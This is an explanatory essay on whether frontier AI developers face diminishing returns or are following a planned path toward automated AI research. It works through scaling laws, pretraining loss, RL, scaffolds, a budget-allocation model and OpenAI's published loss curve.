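# Are frontier AI developers reaching capability limits or following a known path? How to read the evidence

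## The two readings and the technical terms behind them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. For several years they improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text with more computing power. They still train larger models, but much of their effort now goes into training models further on tasks with checkable answers, letting them work longer on each question, and writing software that lets a model open files and run programs. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code combines all these methods. A programmer describes a fault, and the agent tries to repair it in the code.

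People who look at the same tools disagree about why developers build them. The *limits reading* is that the main methods for improving AI are reaching their limits and the tools compensate for this. The *known-path reading* is that the tools are planned steps toward a target that developers have identified and believe they can reach, usually AI that can do AI research.

Each reading combines several claims, and someone can hold one of them without the rest. Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling". He pointed to leaked source code with a large block of hand-written if-then rules at its center. But he also calls Claude Code the biggest advance since the large language model, so he is not describing stagnation. By contrast, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026),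 argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many methods around modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from something simpler, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Separating the claims within each reading requires some technical terms.

### One coding task, from base model to agent

Suppose a calendar program has a function that returns the number of days in a month. It returns 28 for every February, even in leap years, and somebody wants it fixed.

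The work starts much earlier, with *pretraining*, which Greene (2026) describes in *Compression and Intelligence*. The developer sets the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) at random and feeds in text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. After many repetitions, the result is a *base model*. Given the calendar file up to the line about February, a base model will continue it with plausible code. That code may still contain the leap-year bug, because people have written the bug so often that it is also likely text.

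*Reinforcement learning* (RL) changes what counts as success. Developers give the model programming problems that come with tests, let it write several attempts at each, and run the tests automatically. Training then makes attempts like the ones that passed more likely. An answer of 28 days for February 2028 fails its test and gets no reward, however common it is in published code. RL is the best-known part of *post-training*, the name for all changes made to the weights after pretraining.

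*Inference compute* is the computing power a model uses when it answers. A model can reply at once, or it can first write out intermediate steps, such as the rule that years divisible by four are leap years, except centuries not divisible by 400. Each token it writes uses computing power, so longer reasoning uses more, but the model's weights don't change.

So far the model has only produced text, which somebody would still have to paste into the program. Software called a *scaffold*, or harness, does this automatically. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness and divides the harness into six parts. In the calendar case, an observation interface shows the model the file and the failing test. A context manager chooses which other files to include, since the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.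 A control loop calls the model again after every step, and an action interface turns its output into a real edit or command. A store keeps the changed files. A verification layer reruns the tests and can block commands that the agent has no permission to use.

Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it. But Guo and colleagues note that developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the weights, so what belongs to the harness one year may be part of the model the next.

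### Measuring a base model

The standard measure of pretraining is the *pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. It is a base model's average error when it predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate", taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token and averaging the results.

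Suppose each word is one token, and a model gives "really" a probability of 0.02 after "I", "like" 0.20 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.01 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.91, 1.61 and 4.61, and their average is 3.38. If a better model gives "chocolate" 0.04 and the other two words the same probabilities, the average falls to 2.91. Greene uses logarithms to base 2, which express the same quantity in bits. The result is the average number of bits needed to store each token if a compression program uses the model's predictions.

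Real values on code are much lower, because code is more predictable than talk about chocolate. OpenAI tests its base models on held-out material from its own codebase and gets about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Undoing the logarithm gives a typical probability (strictly, a geometric mean) on the correct next token of 37%, 40% and 47%.

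The measure leaves out most of what happened to the calendar program. RL, longer reasoning and a scaffold can turn a failed repair into a working one without changing the base model's loss. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) says the measure omits "at least half the picture". It adds that scores also depend on the test data and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which makes it difficult to compare companies.

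### Diminishing returns were in the formula from the start

Researchers have found that pretraining loss falls with computing power along a regular curve, known as a scaling law:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the compute used in training. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, because nobody can be certain that "chocolate" comes after "I really like". A and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. The term A·C^(−α) is therefore the removable loss. To halve it, a developer must multiply compute by k = 2^(1/α), since k^(−α) must equal 1/2.

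*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported an exponent of about 0.050. At that value, halving the loss takes 2 to the power of 20, or roughly a million, times as much compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that readers can easily miss this on the original chart. Both axes are logarithmic, so a fall in loss from 6 to 3 appears as a straight line even though it takes about a million times the compute.

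The figure of a million needs correcting. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curve without the floor, E, as if all loss could be removed. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) compared that fit with a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, known as Chinchilla, that includes the floor. They traced Kaplan's small exponent to the missing floor, the small size of the models and a count that left out some of each model's parameters (weights). They used two sets of constants for the Chinchilla curve, the original ones and those from a re-analysis associated with the research group Epoch AI. The last two columns below are calculated from the exponents.

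| Fit | Floor E | Exponent α | Compute needed to halve the removable loss | Removable loss left after 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.050 | about 1,000,000 times | 89% |
| Chinchilla, original constants | 1.69 | 0.155 | about 88 times | 70% |
| Chinchilla, Epoch AI constants | 1.82 | 0.178 | about 49 times | 66% |

So 50 to 90 times is the better figure for halving the removable loss. It is less good news than it seems, because the floor stays. With E at 1.82, a model with a loss of 3.0 can never get to 1.5, whatever its developer spends. (These floors belong to the Chinchilla data and tokenizer. OpenAI's 0.76 on its own code has a different floor and does not contradict them.)

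*Diminishing returns* means only that each additional unit of compute yields a smaller improvement than the one before, as in every row of the table. The same pattern holds for model size. Greene compressed a megabyte of 2026 news text using three sizes of the Qwen3 language model. The 0.6-billion-parameter version compressed it to 0.80 bits per byte, the 4-billion version to 0.66 and the 14-billion version to 0.60. The first 3.4 billion extra parameters reduced the figure by about 0.15 bits per byte, and the next 10 billion reduced it by about 0.06.

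Scaling researchers expected diminishing returns. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from their trend but still wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually". Progress can still be fast if the input grows quickly enough. Forethought cites Epoch AI estimates that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, while better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. If the two gains multiply, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year. At that rate, the removable loss on the Chinchilla curve halves every 19 to 22 months. Progress would slow if a shortage of money, electricity, chips or data stopped that growth.

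### What each reading claims

The limits reading contains two claims of very different strength:

- **L1:** Returns to one input have fallen.
- **L2:** Returns to all known inputs have fallen so far that progress slows.

The inputs in question are pretraining compute and data, RL, inference compute and scaffolds, along with better algorithms for any of them. The known-path reading contains three claims:

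- **P1:** Developers have a definite target.
- **P2:** They believe that known methods will reach it.
- **P3:** Those methods will reach it.

P1 and P2 are about what developers intend and think, while P3 is about the technology. A company can be sincere about P1 and P2 and still be wrong about P3.

L1 is easy to establish if it means only that a tenfold increase in pretraining compute removes less loss than the previous tenfold increase did, because this follows from the scaling law. A more interesting claim is that returns have dropped below what the law predicts. Reports in late 2024 that pure scaling was hitting a wall made roughly this claim, and Fortune (2025) traced them to industry leaks.

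Even the stronger version of L1 is consistent with P1, P2 and P3 together. A developer can aim to build AI that does AI research, expect to succeed, and succeed, even as one of its inputs yields less and less. Forethought in effect holds much of this combination. The essay calls the scaling of language models extraordinarily inefficient, but explains that a company might continue anyway because the benefits could be vast and because, at some level of quality, the systems may be able to improve themselves. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gave an example of results improving despite poor returns to one input. It estimated that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%, and that a billion dollars would reach only about 80%. Record pass rates were already higher than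 that, because users had found more inventive ways to apply existing models.

OpenAI's history looks like a longer case of L1 without L2. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the company's pretraining barely advanced in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and nearly all the progress came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

L2 is much harder to establish. Pretraining loss cannot establish it, because the loss covers only one stage. Testing L2 requires a measure that every input can affect, such as a capability index or a time horizon. A *capability index* is a single score that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). A *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports faster progress on three of four such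 metrics since reasoning models appeared, which is the opposite of what L2 predicts, at least in mathematics and programming.

The closest thing to an argued case for L2 is *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Using OpenAI's benchmark data, Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more RL training compute. He argues that RL gave impressive results because developers started from very little RL compute, and that further increases of that size will soon be impractical. Most later gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which makes every use of the model more expensive. This is a serious argument about RL, but it does not establish L2, because it leaves room for gains from longer reasoning and does not cover pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*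 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

If L2 were true, P1 and P2 could still be true, because developers could have a target and a sincere but mistaken belief. L2 conflicts more clearly with P3, but the conflict depends on how far away the target is and how much time is allowed, since slowing progress can still reach a nearby target. L2 and P3 cannot both be true if P3 means that known methods will reach the target on roughly the developers' schedule and budget.

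The two readings can also both be false. Progress might continue at full speed and still miss the target if the target requires something no current method supplies. Marcus leans this way. He sees the rule-based code in Claude Code as real progress but only a starting point, with further work on knowledge, reasoning and models of the world still to come. A chart of rapid improvement therefore counts against L2 without establishing P3.

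## What a change of strategy can and cannot show

Suppose a developer that once used most of its computing power for pretraining now uses half of it for RL, longer reasoning and agents. It may have switched because pretraining stopped improving its models, as the limits reading suggests, or because something else began to work better while pretraining still worked. The change looks the same from outside in both cases. A small model with invented numbers shows what an observer would have to measure to tell them apart.

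### A budget that moves from 80/20 to 50/50

A developer has 100 units of compute a year. It puts x units into pretraining and y units into everything else, so x + y = 100. Its gain, in points on an imaginary capability index, is

gain = a·ln(x) + b·ln(y)

The constants a and b measure how productive each kind of spending is. The natural logarithm builds in diminishing returns, because each doubling of x adds the same number of points but costs twice as much as the doubling before.

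The developer does best when the last unit of compute adds as many points in pretraining as elsewhere. That unit adds about a/x points in pretraining and b/y elsewhere, so the best split is x/y = a/b, or 80/20 when a = 8 and b = 2. Doubling the whole budget then doubles both x and y, which adds (a + b)·ln 2, or 6.9 points.

Now the developer moves to 50/50. That is the best split whenever a and b are equal, and they can become equal in several ways:

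| What happened | a | b | Best split | Points gained by doubling the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 8 | 2 | 80/20 | 6.9 |
| Pretraining got worse | 2 | 2 | 50/50 | 2.8 |
| Everything else got better | 8 | 8 | 50/50 | 11.1 |
| Some of both | 5 | 5 | 50/50 | 6.9 |

Someone who sees only the split can infer the ratio of a to b, but not their sum. The dispute about limits is over the sum, which determines how much progress a bigger budget will produce. In the table, that return differs by a factor of four between developers with identical splits.

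OpenAI made a shift of this kind in 2025. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which broke the pattern of all earlier GPT models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains this mainly as a rise in b. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of post-training now achieved what had previously taken $200 million plus $2 million.

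These are outsiders' rough estimates, but they also explain why such a shift might not last. Tripling an item that makes up 1% of the budget uses only another 2% of it. After a few more triplings, the item is about as large as the rest of the budget, and further growth requires a larger total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

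The model also treats pretraining and RL as separate, but RL starts from the base model, so a better base model changes what RL can achieve. The best split of compute between them can therefore change simply because the budget has grown. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute increased. They attribute this to diminishing returns from pretraining a model of fixed size for longer, which is the mild form of L1, yet the best achievable score kept rising.

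The direction of the shift isn't fixed either. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) calculates the best split in a simplified mathematical model of training. RL's best share first rises and then falls as the total budget grows. It also rises when there are more errors in the labels used for supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which the model learns from supplied answers. Results from chess models and single-layer networks don't show how OpenAI should divide its budget, but they give two more reasons why a developer's split might change while its methods work as well as ever.

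### How far an observation should move a belief

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

The two claims that conflict most directly are L2 (returns to all known inputs have fallen so far that progress slows) and P3 (known methods will reach the developers' target). In the next two cases, a reader starts by giving them even odds. The probabilities in both cases are invented.

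In the first case, a developer releases a new coding agent. If P3 is true, the release was very likely, say 0.9, because agents are a step toward automated research. If L2 is true, it was nearly as likely, say 0.8, because the company needs something to make up for disappointing models. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so the reader's confidence in P3 rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%.

In the second case, a developer doubles its total compute, and its next model improves on a broad capability index by as much as the last one did. Say this has a probability of 0.7 if P3 is true and 0.2 if L2 is true. The likelihood ratio is 3.5, which raises confidence in P3 to 78%.

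Ten independent observations of the weaker kind would have almost the same effect, bringing the reader's probability to 76%. But ten agent launches are hardly independent if the companies are watching one another. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that both claims are false.

Real forecasts can overlap too. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports two forecasters' odds of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil's estimate is around 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo's is more than 50%. If 2029 arrives without one, somebody who had trusted both equally should now put about 62% on Erdil's view being right, or higher if Kokotajlo's figure was well above 50%. Kokotajlo's view would still be plausible, even after the question they disagree about most had been answered.

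### Other reasons for the same conduct

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tried to infer capability limits directly from developers' conduct. Developers were paying for RL environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides. He concluded that developers expect their models to keep generalizing poorly.

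Patel considered the objection that it is cheaper to teach a skill once in training than again for every user. He accepted it for common tools such as browsers, but argued that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. A simpler objection is that customers pay for slides, and a company that expects to automate AI research in two years still needs revenue until then. In the allocation model, strong demand for office software raises the value of b to the company without any change in the technology. Teaching office skills is therefore likely on either reading.

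By November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel had changed his mind and expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he cited results in mathematics and evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. These reasons concern what the systems can do, whereas his earlier inference relied on what the developers had chosen to train.

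A shortage of compute can also lead a developer to use smaller models and more post-training. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. By Epoch AI's account, applying the new post-training methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more time or more experiments than OpenAI could manage. So the choice of a smaller model for GPT-5 doesn't show that a larger one would have been no better. OpenAI may just have been unable to finish a larger one by August 2025.

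OpenAI was in a hurry because of rivals such as Anthropic, whose models had been consistently better at coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster. A company in that position has good reason to copy what worked for its competitor. If several companies do so, the fact that they all built coding agents is closer to one piece of evidence than to several independent ones.

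Safety rules could also change the split. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports a warning from Anthropic that a limit on pretraining would give developers an incentive to get more out of RL. The allocation model shows how this could mislead an outsider. Suppose a is still 8 and b is still 2, but a rule caps pretraining at 50 units. The developer moves to a 50/50 split although pretraining is as productive as ever. If its budget then doubles, all 100 new units must go into RL, which is less productive, and they add only 2·ln 3, or 2.2 points. An outsider would see a changed split and a poor return on the total, much as if pretraining had become less productive. The same pattern would appear if a company held back a large training run for its own safety reasons. The return on the total is good evidence about the technology only when the developer is free to spend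 its budget where it works best.

### Newman's list of signs

Steve Newman's *Are we on the brink of AGI?* (2025) starts from possible futures instead of the developers' motives. The essay, also posted on the forum LessWrong as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, describes the slowest and fastest progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) that Newman could make a case for, then looks for early differences between the two. He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, a wider target than AI that can do AI research.

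In the slow scenario, scaling up data and model size alone stops producing much improvement. Reasoning models keep improving, but mostly on self-contained problems with clear answers. Agents disappoint, AI at most doubles the speed of researchers looking for new ideas, and by 2035 it has changed daily life about as much as the smartphone did. In the fast scenario, machine-generated training data works well, so compute can replace scarce human text and some human talent. AI tools speed up the research that produces better AI tools. Even then, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breaks.

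The change of strategy happens in both scenarios. In one, developers work on reasoning and agents while larger models disappoint. In the other, better data and training techniques drive progress while models stay the same size or even shrink. Newman's list of signs that the world is on the fast path therefore looks elsewhere:

- Reasoning models keep getting better, including at tasks without clear right and wrong answers.
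- AI handles work that doesn't fit in a chat window, such as drafting a marketing campaign from a company's scattered files.
- Systems make fewer silly mistakes and become harder to trick.
- Many people use agents that pursue a goal for hours, and they give them longer and longer tasks.
- Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts who are willing to rearrange their work around AI.
- A larger model brings an advance on many fronts at once, as GPT-4 did.
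- Spending on data centers keeps growing geometrically.
- At least one breakthrough a year matches the arrival of reasoning models.

On the fast path, Newman expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

The first sign is the most useful for separating L2 from P3, because the slow scenario predicts that gains will stay confined to checkable problems. Others are weaker. Newman recommends watching data center spending partly because it reflects the big companies' internal confidence, but that confidence bears on P2 rather than P3. Adoption depends on regulation and habit as well as AI's abilities. Newman accepts that slow adoption outside AI development needn't mean slow progress, provided the same obstacles don't hold up AI development itself.

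Breakthroughs are hard to count. One commenter on LessWrong thought that scaling existing approaches could well make research staff as productive as if they worked ten times faster. The commenter added that full automation would probably need something new, but that this might look like no more of a breakthrough than putting a language model inside an agent loop. Newman's last sign might then not appear on the fast path.

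Newman considered the amount by which AI is speeding up AI research a more important sign than everything on the list, but doubted that anyone outside the frontier companies would be able to see it. Even a measured doubling of research speed wouldn't rule out the slow scenario, which already includes one, so it is more informative to measure whether the speed-up keeps growing. Newman used arithmetic to explain why it might stop at about double. If AI can do half of somebody's work, then making that half 10 times faster raises total output about 1.8-fold, and making it 1,000 times faster still doesn't quite double it.

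### Predictions to fix in advance

A year later Newman helped to write a more cautious account. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported on a workshop about automating AI research, where participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected a slower rise to a plateau. Both groups could explain away contrary evidence. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those expecting a plateau could see a lack of general intelligence, while those expecting rapid progress could see a software problem that better tools would soon fix. When AI automated more research tasks, those expecting rapid progress could see the start of a feedback loop, while those expecting a plateau could reply that these were the tasks easiest to describe and check.

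The absence of an obstacle so far doesn't prove much either. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that the need for high-quality RL environments became clear only after such environments turned out to be useful.

The best protection is to write down what each view predicts before looking at the results. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recommends doing this for whole worldviews, with several indicators for each, because single yes-or-no questions tend to be very narrow. This suits L2 particularly well because L2 requires all the main inputs to weaken together. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) counts four main inputs (pretraining, RL, longer reasoning and scaffolding) and judged in October 2026 that all four were still working.

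A rising time horizon supports P3 only if somebody can say what length of task would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say they don't know which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an AI that could replace a company's programmers. They call this a huge weakness of their earlier method, so they added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programming. People can also disagree about what caused a trend break. Many credit coding agents with Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025, but nostalgebraist, in a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suspects that the company was getting the benefits of large-scale reasoning RL later than OpenAI had.

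Progress can fall behind a forecast without slowing down. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual progress with their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that it was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. At a steady 65%, a year of predicted progress would still happen, but it would take about 18 months. Under L2, the percentage should keep falling.

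Scaffolds are the least obvious case. If they mainly compensate for weak models, the same scaffold should help a strong model less than a weak one, but if they give a capable model more to work with, it should help the strong model at least as much. The benefit could also shrink because developers have trained the model to do the scaffold's job, which is a form of progress. It is therefore safer to also compare how different models perform in the same scaffold. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains. Even if that is right, it only limits what adding agents can achieve, and a better model in the same scaffold could still do more.

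| Evidence | Prediction if L2 is true | Prediction if P3 is true | Main weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Falls more slowly than the scaling law implies, and better algorithms don't make up for it | Keeps falling, or flattens while other inputs take over | Covers only one input, so a poor result is compatible with P3 |
| RL returns | Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds less, even on better base models | Gains continue and spread to tasks without checkable answers | Early gains may be large only because developers started from very little RL |
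| Scaffold gains by model strength | Shrink on stronger models, and new models add little in a fixed scaffold | Hold or grow on stronger models, and new models keep adding in a fixed scaffold | Gains also shrink when training moves the scaffold's job into the model |
| Capability trends | Slopes fall although total spending on the inputs grows | Slopes hold or rise, including on long and messy tasks | Progress can be fast and still miss the target |
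| Research speed | Rises and then levels off, perhaps near a doubling | Keeps rising and extends to choosing what to study | Most of the data is inside the companies |
| Dated forecasts | Reality falls further behind the developers' schedules each year | Reality keeps up, or runs late at a steady pace | Many forecasts are vague, and the two sides' forecasts overlap |
| Spending | Growth stalls once developers see poor returns | Growth continues until money, chips or power run short | Measures what developers and investors believe |

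## Published pretraining loss curves

Much of the early support for the limits reading came from press reports in late 2024, in which anonymous employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic said their next models were falling short of expectations. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gathers their claims. OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's new Gemini was also improving more slowly than expected, despite more data and computing power. Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, whose performance was disappointing for its size and cost.

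A shortage of data was part of the problem. Developers had already used much of the good text on the web, and text written by AI models was a poor replacement. OpenAI found that pretraining Orion on AI-written text made it too similar to earlier models. All three companies were moving effort from pretraining to fine-tuning and longer reasoning. DeepLearning.AI concluded that the scaling curves might be flattening but that overall progress was not slowing, which is L1 without L2.

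OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The comparison with GPT-3 had made it look worse than it was. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* say that each whole version number conventionally stands for a hundredfold increase in scale, so half a version would be about tenfold. On the Chinchilla curve, 100 times the compute removes 51% to 56% of the removable loss, and 10 times removes 30% to 34%. Orion should therefore have improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 did on GPT-3, even if pretraining followed the scaling law exactly. Outsiders needed loss figures to tell whether Orion also fell short of the law, and OpenAI published none until November 2026.

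### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki released the losses of 13 models on November 22, 2026. He wanted developers to agree on safety standards based on loss, and accepted that competitors would learn more about where OpenAI stood.

OpenAI had been testing its models on its own code for some time before 2026. In *GPT 4.5*, its staff call the internal codebase their best held-out test, because they know the code is not on the web. They joke that "a model is its monorepo loss", a monorepo being a single repository for all of a company's code. The dramatic curve is therefore probably not why OpenAI chose the test in 2026.

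The table shows some of the results. The rounded values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are from overfeed.news, and the rest are from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The last column is calculated from the losses.

| Model | Date | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
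| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| o1 | late 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

GPT-5.2, from December 2025, still scored close to GPT-4, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. The improvement began with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 reached roughly the level of GPT-4.5. The early part of the 2026 drop in loss therefore only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached with a large model in February 2025, while losses below about 0.876 were new.

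The flat stretch also contains fewer pretraining runs than models. OpenAI built o1 by applying RL to GPT-4o, which doesn't change the base model's loss, so those two points could not have differed however pretraining was going. o3 may belong to the same family, since its loss is very close to theirs.

Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, summarized the curve with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss falls by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability of the correct token grows by about 2% a year at the earlier rate (from 40% to 41%, say) and by about 17% at the later rate. The fit excludes the unreleased model.

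The ratio of seven is much less certain than the bend. METR puts it at four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The steep line covers less than a year and only a handful of models. The ratio is also sensitive to the earlier slope, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in it. If that slope were 0.016 instead of 0.022, the same fall in 2026 would give a ratio of almost ten.

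Straight-line fits also hide that loss tends to fall in steps. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely moved for a year. METR's fit includes that drop in the "slow" period. Without it, the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would look even flatter.

Still, if effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the curve should gradually level off, because each year removes the same fraction of a shrinking reducible loss. OpenAI's curve instead bent downward in 2026, so either the inputs to pretraining improved abruptly or something about the measurement changed.

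### Could the measurement have produced the bend?

Toby Ord, who also doubts that RL will scale well, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. One of his concerns is that recent models train on more code. A developer that raises the share of code in its training data will get a lower loss on code, even if the model improves at nothing else. Raschka takes the curve as evidence that pretraining is not plateauing. He says future gains may come from fairly boring work, such as deciding how much code to include.

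Ivanov partly answers this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured the losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download), from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, on three collections of text: web pages, code and a miscellaneous mix. All the text was newer than the models' training data, and he adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. Losses on the three collections correlated strongly. When he used loss and release date together to predict a model's capability score, his results were nearly the same whichever collection he chose. He concluded that the focus on code probably doesn't matter much.

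This makes code a reasonable stand-in for text in general. But it doesn't rule out a sharp change in OpenAI's training data mix in 2026, because a correlation across 19 models from other developers could easily hold despite one such exception. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing losses on ordinary prose for the same 13 models.

OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o may also distort the comparison, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for it. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Averaging the same total loss over fewer tokens gives a higher loss per token. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code (an invented figure), GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would correspond to 0.96 on the new scale, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a clear improvement instead of a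 negligible one.

So an uncorrected tokenizer switch would make 2023 and 2024 look flatter than they were. It would not explain a fall two years later, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Measuring loss in bits per byte, as Greene did with the Qwen3 models, avoids the problem because the number of bytes in a file doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

OpenAI also admits that its held-out sample is small. Chance errors are a minor worry, since every model is tested on the same text and chance would not push successive models in the same direction. An unusual sample would be a bigger problem. If it contained a lot of code that uses recent software libraries, for example, newer models would do better partly because their training data included material about those libraries.

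Ord's point about code is the strongest of these objections and could explain some of the drop. The effect would have to be very large to explain all of it, because loss fell from about 0.90 to 0.761, roughly four times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, also doubts that the shape is an artifact, though he doesn't rule it out.

### Two years of progress released at once

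If the bend is real, it may reflect a backlog of improvements that OpenAI applied all at once, as gw (2026) proposes in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong. gw regards it as common knowledge in the field that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's account, OpenAI's researchers kept finding improvements in the meantime, but no successful large run used them until the company solved its problems. This would explain the bend without a sudden, several-fold speedup in pretraining research itself, such as one from AI doing much of the work.

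The main evidence is a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint, and gw puts five or six months between it and the base model behind GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that a developer's largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for a few successive increases in scale, possibly overlapping. OpenAI also had computing power it had not yet used for pretraining. gw calls such a series of increases "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out, but doesn't claim that it definitely happened.

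The size of the fall roughly fits this account. With an assumed floor, the scaling law gives the increase in effective compute needed to lower loss from 0.904 to 0.761. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor for its code, so this estimate uses a guess of 0.5. The loss above the floor then falls from 0.404 to 0.261, which requires 12 to 17 times as much effective compute under the Chinchilla exponents. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, as Epoch AI estimated, two years of unused improvements would multiply effective compute by nine. Slightly larger runs would supply the rest.

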